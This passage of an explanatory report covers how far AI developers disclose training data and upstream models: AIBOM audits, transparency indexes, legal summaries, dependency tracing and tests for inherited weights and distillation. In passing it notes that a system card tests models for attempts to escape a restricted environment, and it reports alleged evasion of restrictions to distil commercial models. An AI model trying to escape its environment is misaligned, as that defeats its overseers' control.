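Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove this pattern for a simplified model in which the data fall into groups of interchangeable examples. In any group of two or more, each example has a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value equal to the group's total effect divided by its size. They conclude that an example's value depends on what else is in the data, which a single number cannot express. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the pattern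 with a few points in clusters. Only the point that had a cluster to itself had a leave-one-out effect above zero, and it also had the highest Shapley value.

Sharing out credit or money by Shapley value can reward copying. If a website copies the only forum thread about the error code, the original author's Shapley value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the copier gets the other 0.4. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) calls this unfair, since the copy adds no information, and proposes a version that accounts for how the data are related.

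There are other reasonable ways to divide the credit besides the Shapley value. The Shapley value is the only one that meets four particular conditions, including that the shares add up to the total, but *Data Banzhaf* (2022) explains that it belongs to a wider family of measures called semivalues. Another semivalue, the Banzhaf value, averages a document's effect over every possible combination of the other documents, rather than over every order. For A there are four combinations (neither B nor C, B alone, C alone, or both), and A makes a difference only in the first. Its share is therefore 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, and the three shares add up to 0.6 instead of 0.8.

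When several sources contain the same information, there is no single answer to whether a model relied on one of them. Document A was used in training. Removing it alone would have changed nothing, but removing it along with B and C would have reduced performance by 0.8. A's fair share of that drop is 0.27 or 0.2, depending on how fairness is defined. A complete list would include A, B and C, but none of these numbers. Calculating them exactly could mean training a separate model for each of the eight combinations of documents, and the number of combinations doubles with every extra document. In practice researchers use estimates, which have their own problems.

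### Seeing inside a system

Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that people too easily equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. One of the political ones is that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. Others apply directly to a complete list. They argue that people come to understand a complex system by interacting with it as well as by looking inside, and that even its builders may be unable to explain it. Their examples include photo software that misidentified Black people, where the engineers had full access but could not say exactly where the fault arose.

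Fully open models are a fair test of this argument because secrecy can't explain a failure to understand them. One is Stanford's Marin, which shares its code, data, settings, experiments and training logs, according to *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025). *OPEN-1B* goes further by letting outsiders replay its training exactly.

The training of *OPEN-1B* mostly supports Ananny and Crawford. In an early version, after about 2,000 steps, the adjustments to the first part of the network grew out of control while the rest trained normally. Donaghy and colleagues had access to all the code and data, but they found the cause only by experiment. They replaced five suspected parts one at a time, including the learning rate and the program that chose the data, and the fault remained. It disappeared when they replaced the layers that store weights as 8-bit numbers.

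But the same episode is a good argument for openness. Only someone with all the parts could have swapped them one by one, which is the kind of interaction Ananny and Crawford recommend. Given enough money, an outsider could do similar experiments with the published code and data, but not with only a list of the parts.

Donaghy and colleagues make the stronger claim that their method lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in the model. This doesn't follow, because an auditor who knew exactly which documents the developers used would still have to find out what the model had learned from them. Reading them all is unrealistic, since the published dataset contains 332 million documents and a person who read one a minute without sleeping would need more than 600 years. Software can search them, but somebody has to know what to search for and care enough to do it. *Transparent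 to whom* similarly argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Even the developers of *OPEN-1B*, who had a record of every input, found out how well the finished model answers questions by asking it some and marking the answers.

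## Audits of what developers have published

The developers of *OPEN-1B* published nearly everything someone would need to rebuild their model, but most developers publish far less. Several groups of researchers have measured how much is missing by comparing published documents with a list of what they should contain. Their audits cover models that anyone can download, the flagship models of large companies, and the summaries that the law now requires developers to publish.

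### AIBOMs for models on Hugging Face

The largest of these audits was automated. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) took a snapshot of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They generated an AIBOM for each one with a free program from OWASP, a software security organisation. The program reads what the developer has put on the model's page, including the model card, licence and configuration files, and converts it to CycloneDX, a standard machine-readable format. The study therefore measures how much of an AIBOM a program can fill in from what developers had already published.

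The same program scores each file out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories and awards each category's points in proportion to how many of that category's fields have an entry.

| Category | Examples of fields | Points available | Average share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | File format, format version, serial number | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | Purpose, supplier, compliance with standards | 20 | 40% |
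| Basic component information | Name, version, licence, description | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | Datasets, limitations, safety risks, intended use | 30 | 20% |
| External references | Links to the website, source code and paper | 10 | 68% |

The program then takes 10% off the score if two or three critical fields are missing, or 20% if four or more are. It takes off another 5% if at least five fields from a less critical group are missing. The average final score was 54.3.

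That sounds like half of a complete AIBOM, but much of it comes from entries that contain almost no information about the model. The four required fields give the name of the file format, the version of that format, the file's own serial number and the file's own version. The program can fill these in for any model at all. It also always knows the model's name and the address of its page. A file with the lowest share that Erfan and colleagues found in every category would still score

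(20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5) × 0.95 ≈ 46.6

after a 5% penalty, and 46.6 is indeed the lowest score in the study. The highest is 68.7. Everything that distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one therefore has to fit into the 22 points between them.

An AIBOM can be valid and nearly empty because the validating program checks the file's structure, not the content of its fields. Nearly every file had a description of the model, for example, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

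Only 38,542 files, or 39%, had an entry for datasets. Even this figure can overstate completeness, because a developer who used ten datasets gets the same credit for listing one of them, or a wrong one, as for listing all ten. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 files by hand to confirm that they had recorded the scores correctly, but this check did not cover whether the entries were true. None of the fields they report on is for upstream models.

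Some of the gaps probably come from the program. None of the files had an entry for intended use, a standard section of model cards. It is much more likely that the program failed to extract this section than that nearly 98,000 developers left it out. Developers' habits clearly matter too. Among models whose page links to a research paper, 65% had an entry for datasets, compared with 35% of the rest.

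The washing-machine shop's owner would learn little from this study about the rented model, because closed models are not on Hugging Face for the program to read. Auditing those models requires looking at what the companies publish.

### Scores for the large developers

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have audited what foundation model developers publish. The latest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company built its flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies sent in their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.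 The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

Human scorers can reject an uninformative answer, which the OWASP program mostly can't. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have for the point.

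Twenty of the indicators are about training data. Twelve cover how the company acquired the data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover properties of the processed data, such as its size and mix of languages. For each kind of data, including licensed, user-generated and synthetic data, the company has to name the five largest sources. On average, companies earned 31% of the points for acquisition and 15% for properties. OpenAI earned one of the twelve acquisition points, Anthropic three and Google four. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals between AI companies and publishers.

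The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports this as a real decline but notes that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are revised, and only 9 are unchanged. Several of the revised indicators are stricter, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points.

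The companies in the index had also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored four for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. This average isn't directly comparable with the 58 from 2024 either, because five of that year's fourteen companies were no longer in the index.

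The share of contacted companies that agreed to send a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This affects the scores because many companies had published information for the first time in their 2024 reports. Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, was one of two returning companies that did not send a report in 2025.

Some of the decline occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing and energy it had used for training, but did not in 2025. Still, the size of the overall fall is weak evidence of how much companies' behaviour changed. The low scores for training data are better evidence about disclosure, because they appeared in all three editions, under both the old and the new questions.

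IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history. It earned all 34 points for information about how it built its model, including all 20 for training data. A company could earn full marks without declaring every input. The researchers asked for only the top five sources of each kind, because companies had disclosed nothing when asked for all of them. They also gave credit when a company lacked some information but said so and named whoever had it, and usually when a contract prevented disclosure.

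The index also provides a check on the AIBOM scores. In the Hugging Face study, a program scored files by counting filled fields, and the 269 files that tied for the top score included versions of both IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama 4. In the index, where people read and scored the answers, IBM received 95 for a Granite model and Meta received 31 for Llama 4.

### Legal summaries in the EU and California

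Taking part in the index was voluntary, but the EU's public summaries are compulsory. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. Enforcement began in August. The researchers' website, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since collected 80 summaries and graded 64 of them.

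Each summary gets two grades between A+ and F. The grade for transparency depends on whether the information is clear, comprehensive and detailed enough. The grade for usefulness depends on whether people could actually use the document to exercise their rights, such as copyright and data protection. Counting the plus grades with the plain ones, the results are:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
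|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The typical summary is a mediocre description of the training data and is even less useful to people who want to act on it. Suppose the owner of a repair forum wants to know whether a developer trained on the forum's threads. A summary might correctly report that the developer collected web pages with its own crawler, and explain what the crawler does, without giving the owner enough to make a complaint. The AI Accountability Lab describes the main faults as vague or missing information and documents that are hard to find. Its researchers spent more effort on finding the summaries than on anything else, because developers don't publish them in a consistent place.

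The best grades went mostly to European developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The companies whose models a shop is most likely to rent did worse. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+. These are the researchers' own grades and have no legal force. The EU's AI Office is investigating compliance separately.

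The researchers also list 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which they found none. Fourteen are from Google, and four are IBM Granite models newer than the one that earned IBM its 95. Another is Palmyra X5, the model that put the company Writer among the three top scorers in the Stanford index. So a company can answer a long questionnaire from researchers and still not publish the required summary, or publish it where specialists can't find it. The list is preliminary, and the researchers ask readers to send in any summaries it misses.

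For California's law, the evidence is a comparison of the first few disclosures, not a count. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted disclosures by the time the law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's short document lists its sources as public data, data from partners, information from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged in it that datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic's document is the most detailed and includes some information about how the company acquired and processed its data. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

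These documents would still score well if an auditor only counted the required items. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that OpenAI's short summary touches on all twelve, so it would score twelve out of twelve, just as the OWASP program gives full marks for required fields. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic follow the law's wording closely but leave out details of particular datasets.

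The legislature is partly responsible for the vagueness. Early versions of the bill required "a description" of the datasets, but legislators reduced this to "a high-level summary" after companies objected that the rules would expose trade secrets. xAI sued to block the law, but it has published an EU summary for Grok 4.5. The AI Accountability Lab graded that summary C for both transparency and usefulness, a higher usefulness grade than OpenAI or Anthropic has received for any model.

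### Training data in the newest system cards

The law requires developers to write the summaries, but they choose what goes in their system cards. Anthropic's newest system card is still mostly about tests.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but gives the training section only one sentence, which says it has no meaningful differences from previous versions. Most of the review's other 36 headings cover Anthropic's tests, on subjects such as biological threats, hacking, honesty and attempts to escape from a restricted environment. The training section describes a "proprietary mix" of data. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic also mentions removing duplicates and filtering the data with classifiers, which it does not name.

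The page numbers show the imbalance. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another review, reports that the Fable 5 card is 319 pages long. In the contents list for Claude Opus 5's card, the sections on training data, crowd workers and Anthropic's usage policy all start on page 10.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can be compared on three points:

- **Sources.** Anthropic's cards and OpenAI's Californian document both describe broad categories, such as public data and private or partner data. OpenAI also mentions information from its users. Google's Californian statement is about as general and covers many products at once.
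- **Synthetic data.** Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they use them. Anthropic adds that other models generated them.
- **Upstream models.** Anthropic does not name those other models in its recent cards. In the 2025 index, OpenAI and Google earned no point for disclosing which models their flagship models derived from. Anthropic did earn that point, for Claude 4.

The AI Accountability Lab's lists do not yet include EU summaries for Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or any version of Google's Gemini 4, so the lists cannot yet fill these gaps for the newest models. The nearest Google model with a grade is Gemini 3 Pro, which got C+ for transparency and C for usefulness.

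Companies have good commercial reasons to write their documents this way. Wan and colleagues point out that test results help sell a model, while details of the training data could help plaintiffs in a copyright lawsuit. Twelve of the thirteen companies in their index published tests of their models' capabilities.

The tests can help a reader predict what a model will do, but they are harder to interpret without information about the training data. If a company tests its model on a hundred questions about washing machines, and all hundred were in the training data with their answers, the model could get them right from memory and still fail on a customer's new question. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts others would need to repeat their capability tests.

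### What low scores can prove

The audits show that current declarations are incomplete, often badly so. They don't show that a complete inventory of a foundation model is impossible, because companies with the same kind of technology got very different scores. On acquiring data, for example, IBM earned every point and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. If OpenAI publishes one sentence about its sources, that reflects what it was willing to publish and is very little evidence of how much it could have disclosed.

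IBM's high score shows that developers could disclose much more than most of them do, but not that the largest developers could list everything. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion weights cost about $10 million to develop, a small amount for a large AI company. A developer with a much bigger model may have far more sources and upstream models to trace, including some it doesn't know about.

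These auditors compared each document with a form or a set of questions, so they could notice an empty field or a vague answer, but not a dataset missing from an answer that otherwise looked complete. Finding a missing dataset takes a second record to compare with the first. For example, the AI Accountability Lab gave SmolLM3's EU summary a B+ for both transparency and usefulness, among the better results. But a developer could earn that grade without mentioning Llama, the upstream model that Adhikesaven and colleagues found by tracing one of SmolLM3's declared datasets.

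## Upstream models: evidence from public records and from the models themselves

Dataset pages, training scripts and technical reports sometimes name upstream models that the final model's own documentation leaves out. Measurable traces in the final model's weights or answers can also reveal some upstream models missing from an inventory.

### How one model shapes another

Developers use upstream models in several ways, and each could affect what the shop's chatbot says about a blocked drain pump. The most direct way is to reuse weights. A developer can train a finished model further (fine-tuning), average the weights of several models, or cut parts out of a large model to make a small one. The new model starts with much of what the old one had learned, possibly including the error code.

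Other upstream models write, rewrite, transcribe or filter the training data. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super partly on maths problems and solutions generated by models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. In this kind of training, called distillation, the older model is the teacher and the newer one is the student. If a model transcribing a scanned washing-machine manual misreads a digit, the new model may learn the wrong error code. A filtering model that scores textbooks above chatty forum threads might discard the only explanation of that code.

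In post-training, developers often use upstream models as judges. The research institute Ai2 used Qwen3 32B to score some of the answers its Olmo 3 models gave during training, on questions whose answers a program couldn't check. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with a reward model, which scores answers, that was itself built from a Qwen model. A judge that gives high scores to confident answers could make the shop's chatbot more confident about old machines without supplying any facts about them. Experiments described in the next section found that generated data can also pass on a teacher model's traits in ways that people reading the data can't see.

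### Tracing declared models with ModSleuth

Adhikesaven and colleagues collected these examples with ModSleuth, a system in which an AI agent, Claude Code, reads public documents and builds a graph of what each model depends on. The graph includes direct dependencies and indirect ones, such as a test whose results changed the developers' plans, but leaves out models that a developer mentions only for comparison.

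ModSleuth starts from one release and gathers its official documents, including technical reports, model and dataset pages, code and blog posts. It extracts the models and datasets they mention and tries to identify exactly what each name refers to. For example, "Olmo 3 32B" could mean any of several versions, and datasets often appear under internal names. When the evidence doesn't show which version is meant, ModSleuth records only what is known, such as the family and size.

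Next, ModSleuth reads the documents again and links the names. Each link records the two items, what the upstream one did, and where the evidence is. ModSleuth rejects links without evidence. If documents conflict, a separate audit stage examines the case and can pass it to a person. ModSleuth then repeats the process for the upstream models and datasets it has found, and for theirs in turn.

ModSleuth found 1,060 verified dependencies in four releases with unusually full documentation. GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose AI systems given the same task in a single prompt, found 314.

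| Release | Developer | Most found by any other system | Found by ModSleuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 91 | 305 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 156 | 613 |
| DR Tulu | Ai2 | 46 | 44 |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 77 | 98 |

The third column doesn't add up to 314 because different systems came closest on different releases. Nearly all of ModSleuth's advantage comes from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers prepared their data in many stages. For DR Tulu, which has only 17 recorded upstream items, a single prompt to GPT-5.5 Pro worked slightly better than ModSleuth.

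A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each link by reading the evidence and searching the web for confirmation. It marked each link as verified, refuted or unclear, and only verified links counted. ModSleuth also runs on Claude, so the extraction and the checking could share the same mistakes, as Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows how many dependencies ModSleuth missed. The researchers tried to draw a complete graph by hand, but after many hours on one model they still didn't have a reasonably full one.

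Merging the four investigations and counting everything upstream of each release raised the total to 1,654 links. Of these, 813 connect a model to its training data. Another 350 are operations on the data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, and 463 are indirect. One model inherited weights from another in only 28. The longest chains, for two versions of Olmo 3, go back eight steps.

These numbers count links and do not measure influence. A model that starts from another model's weights inherits much of what that model learned, while a model used to filter data may have affected only one small dataset. But the counts show that a family tree based only on inherited weights would omit most of the recorded links.

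They also help explain why automatically generated AIBOMs contain so little. The full graph has 9,112 links, including many for relatives of the four releases. For about 60% of the links, ModSleuth found evidence only in technical reports, training code and other documents, not on a Hugging Face card. The OWASP program from the previous section, which fills in AIBOMs from Hugging Face pages, would probably have missed most of those.

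Some of the links are inferred. DR Tulu's developers say in the main text of their paper that OpenAI models generated its training data. In an appendix, they mention further data from ScholarQA, a research tool whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Adhikesaven and colleagues therefore list Claude as an upstream model of DR Tulu. They are probably right, but a default setting is weaker evidence than a log showing which model ran.

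The graph can also affect how people read test results. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and then reported the model's score on those tasks as one of its headline results. This doesn't necessarily mean the model saw the answers, but anyone using the score to predict how well it repairs unfamiliar software would want to know about the connection.

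### From Llama's ratings to SmolLM3

SmolLM3 is connected to Llama through the classifier that selected the web pages in FineMath. That classifier was trained on Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational various texts were.

The evidence is spread over three documentation pages. SmolLM3's model card lists FineMath as a training source, and FineMath's card describes filtering with a classifier, but only the classifier's card mentions Llama's ratings. A reader who stopped at the first or second page would not learn about Llama.

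SmolLM3 relies on Llama in the provenance sense, although Llama didn't write the pages in FineMath. It is unknown whether SmolLM3 relies on Llama counterfactually, because Adhikesaven and colleagues did not train another SmolLM3 on pages chosen with a different model's help. If another model would have picked mostly the same pages, replacing Llama would have made little difference. Knowing about the chain doesn't help much with prediction either, since a reader couldn't tell from it which maths questions SmolLM3 will get wrong.

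For legal purposes, it may be enough to know which upstream models were used. Llama 3's licence forbids using the model's outputs to improve other large language models, except those derived from Llama. Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether this applies when Llama's ratings are used to train a classifier, which then selects data for another model. Ai2 seems to have taken such questions seriously when it made Olmo 3. It replaced Llama with Qwen models in some existing methods for preparing maths and code data, and kept only the reasoning examples from one NVIDIA dataset that did not involve Llama.

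ModSleuth can find only what someone has published, so Adhikesaven and colleagues call their graphs a lower bound and warn against comparing models by their number of dependencies. They found 409 upstream items for the Instruct version of Olmo 3. A closed model whose developer published two paragraphs about its training might appear to have almost none, but that wouldn't be evidence that the developer used fewer.

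### Testing for undeclared ancestry

Finding an upstream model that nobody has declared requires tests on the models themselves. The simplest tests need only the ability to send prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) check whether one model is a modified version of another by giving both the same short random prompts. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", and calculate how often the two models produce the same next token:

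μ = number of matching tokens / number of prompts

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the comparison is repeated with a set of control models. A model counts as derived from a suspected parent only if it matches the parent significantly more often than it matches any control.

Suppose a model matches its suspected parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 40%. This gap is nearly eight times the standard error, so chance would almost never produce it. A gap of one percentage point would be smaller than the standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 300,000 prompts, even a one-point gap would be statistically significant, but it might only mean that two developers had trained on similar websites.

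Nikolić and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested their method on more than 600 fairly small models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the models they identified as derived were in fact derived, and they caught 80–90% of all derived models. More prompts caught more of them but also produced more false accusations. The controls mattered even more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls, fewer than one in ten accusations was correct in the more varied of their two collections. The method also assumes that nobody is deliberately disguising a model.

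Anyone who has both sets of weights can get much stronger evidence. Each layer of a network contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. When two developers start separately from random weights, unit 5 in one model doesn't especially resemble unit 5 in the other. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order.

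Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measure how closely the pairs follow the original order. From this they compute a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the models had started independently. A tester who flags two models as related only when the p-value is below 0.01 should wrongly flag about 1% of unrelated model pairs.

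Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design and identified all 69 related pairs. The test worked even for a descendant of Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. In a separate comparison, they confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, without changing the model's answers. So Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, which compares two sets of connections that a cheat would have to shuffle in the same way. This test has no mathematical guarantee on how often it wrongly calls two models related, but it separated related from unrelated models in their experiments. It can also compare individual layers. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used as the starting point for each layer of the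 smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Companies that sell a model as an online service don't usually hand over its weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a test for this situation that uses the order of the training data. Models memorise recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The original developer can therefore take a sample of its training texts, find out how probable the suspect model considers each one, and calculate a rank correlation:

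ρ(probability of each text, position of the text in training)

If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should not tend to give higher probabilities to texts that came later in training. Among more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text (100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo). It also needs the parent model's training data in the order it was used, which few outsiders have for a closed model.

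One version of Pythia was documented as having trained on a dataset from which the developers had removed duplicates. Using the same test, Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it had trained on the dataset with the duplicates left in. An auditor who checked only whether the dataset field had an entry would have accepted the documentation.

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) looked for looser relationships, such as two models of different sizes from the same series. They measured the overall magnitude of the weights in each layer and correlated the resulting profiles. On more than 110 pairs of models, this separated unrelated models, models from the same series and models with a shared base more clearly than three earlier methods, one of which did worse than chance at distinguishing unrelated models from members of the same series. The method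 helps identify a model's maker, but two models of different sizes can have similar profiles without either containing the other's weights.

Inherited weights usually remain detectable after ordinary modifications. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports scores for descendants of small GPT-2 models on a scale where an exact copy gets about 1. The average was 0.98 after fine-tuning and 0.94 after pruning that removed 30% to 70% of the weights. Each average comes from only a few models.

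### Tests for distillation

The weight tests can't detect distillation. A student model can learn from millions of a teacher's answers while starting from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues explicitly count the two models as independent. *Training Leaves Traces* also classifies distilled students as unrelated to their teachers.

One way to look for distillation is to measure how probable a student considers a possible teacher's writing. The difficulty is that some writing is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They calculate each model's average loss on the teacher's text, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability:

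score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student

Suppose the student's loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.9 between the two versions, and its loss on teacher B's answers falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The loss is still lower on B's answers, but it fell more on A's, giving A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.1, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from known teachers and kept the 19 that the training improved. Their method identified the correct teacher among four candidates for all 19. Without the earlier version, raw probabilities never identified the right teacher when it was Qwen3 8B or GPT-OSS 120B. The conditions were favourable because each student had only one teacher and learned from it in the last stage of training. They leave cases with several teachers, several stages or rewritten text to future work. The method also requires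 token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide.

When applied to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the method identified DeepSeek R1 as the best match among the candidate teachers. This is evidence of possible distillation, but it is weaker than the results for students with known teachers. Many current models may have learned from one another, so a good match could be a model related to the real teacher.

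Other tests take more work to run. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train two groups of models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one only on reference answers, and then check which group a suspect model resembles. In a preliminary study with one teacher, they detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02.

A teacher's developer can also watermark the model's output in advance by hiding a statistical pattern in its choice of words. In *TextSeal* (2026), students that learned from watermarked solutions to 5,000 maths problems inherited a detectable form of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a way to look for such patterns through an online service alone. But the evidence weakens if the student's developer rewrites the teacher's text first or continues training afterwards.

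| Test | What it looks for | Access needed | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Modified copies | Prompts to the suspect, parent and control models | 90–95% of accusations correct; 80–90% of copies found |
| Zhu and colleagues | Inherited weights | Weights of both models | All 69 related pairs found; tester sets the false-alarm rate |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Modified copies | Prompts to the suspect; the parent's training data in order | p-value of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six of over 40 cases |
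| Rawat and colleagues | Distillation from one teacher | Token probabilities, an earlier version, candidate teachers | Correct teacher for 19 of 19 students |

### Dependencies that leave no trace

None of these tests would reveal the route from Llama to SmolLM3. SmolLM3 learned from ordinary web pages that a classifier had selected. It didn't inherit Llama's weights by that route or learn from text that Llama had written. The selection of pages may well have affected what SmolLM3 knows, but an outsider who noticed that it was good at school mathematics couldn't tell whether Llama, another model or a person had chosen them.

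Adhikesaven and colleagues argue that using other models to filter data, read scanned pages, rewrite text, judge outputs or generate synthetic data leaves little or no trace in a model's weights, so it is difficult or impossible to discover unless someone discloses it. Synthetic data is a partial exception, because the distillation tests can sometimes identify a teacher model from its student's outputs. An indirect dependency, such as a model that helped a developer choose between two drafts, may leave nothing to measure.

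The strongest tests therefore apply to inherited weights, which account for only 28 of the 1,654 links in ModSleuth's graph. Those links may be among the most important, because a flaw in a base model can easily pass to its descendants. But even if every test came back clean, a model could still have dozens of undeclared upstream models.

Limited access restricts the tests further. The owner of the washing-machine shop can send prompts to the rented model, so they could try Nikolić and colleagues' method with some well-known open models as possible parents. This might reveal that the supplier had fine-tuned one of them, but it could not show which models were used to filter the supplier's data.

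### How Cursor's base model came to light

In March 2026, Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2 without disclosing at the time that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Accounts differ on who discovered the dependency. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Moonshot employees found it by examining the model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Either way, outsiders found the dependency before Cursor confirmed it. The Decoder also reports that Cursor had a commercial licence through Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, so the missing declaration doesn't mean that Cursor used Kimi without permission.

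Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. VentureBeat argued from this figure that the base model matters less than people might think. But the share of computing doesn't measure counterfactual reliance. Without Kimi or a similar base, Cursor would have had to start from random weights, and the same amount of further training might have produced a much worse model. To measure what Kimi contributed, someone would have to repeat Cursor's training from a different starting point.

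Unlike Llama's route into SmolLM3, this dependency could easily have been declared in one line under lineage in an AIBOM. A customer who later heard about a security flaw in Kimi K2.5 would then have known to ask whether Composer 2 had it too. Cursor has since described the Kimi base in a technical paper, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor still has not disclosed the additional training data for the next version, Composer 2.5.

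### The US advisory on distillation

Much larger allegations followed in September 2026, when three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers and shared subscriptions to get around regional restrictions and avoid detection. The agencies accept that distillation is generally legitimate, but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

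If the allegations are right, these are undeclared dependencies on a very large scale. They would also change how people interpret other published facts, such as DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

Some of the dates conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the entry lists only R1 and V3. These conflicts make the list unreliable as a record of which models were used to train which, though they don't refute the broader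 accusation.

Rawat and colleagues point out that AI companies detect distillation mostly from their own records of accounts, internet addresses and unusual patterns of use. These records can show that another company collected millions of answers, which an outsider with only the finished model could not prove. They can't show by themselves that the company trained on those answers, or which of its models learned from them. Tests on the finished models could help show this, but the agencies describe several teachers for each company, and the method of Rawat and colleagues doesn't yet cover that case.

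The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development. This claim goes beyond provenance, because it implies that the companies' models would have been much worse without distillation. The agencies also say that distillation has significantly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their training costs. Account records do not show how much distillation contributed, because they show what a company collected but not how good its models would have been without it.

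## Experiments in which the training data were known

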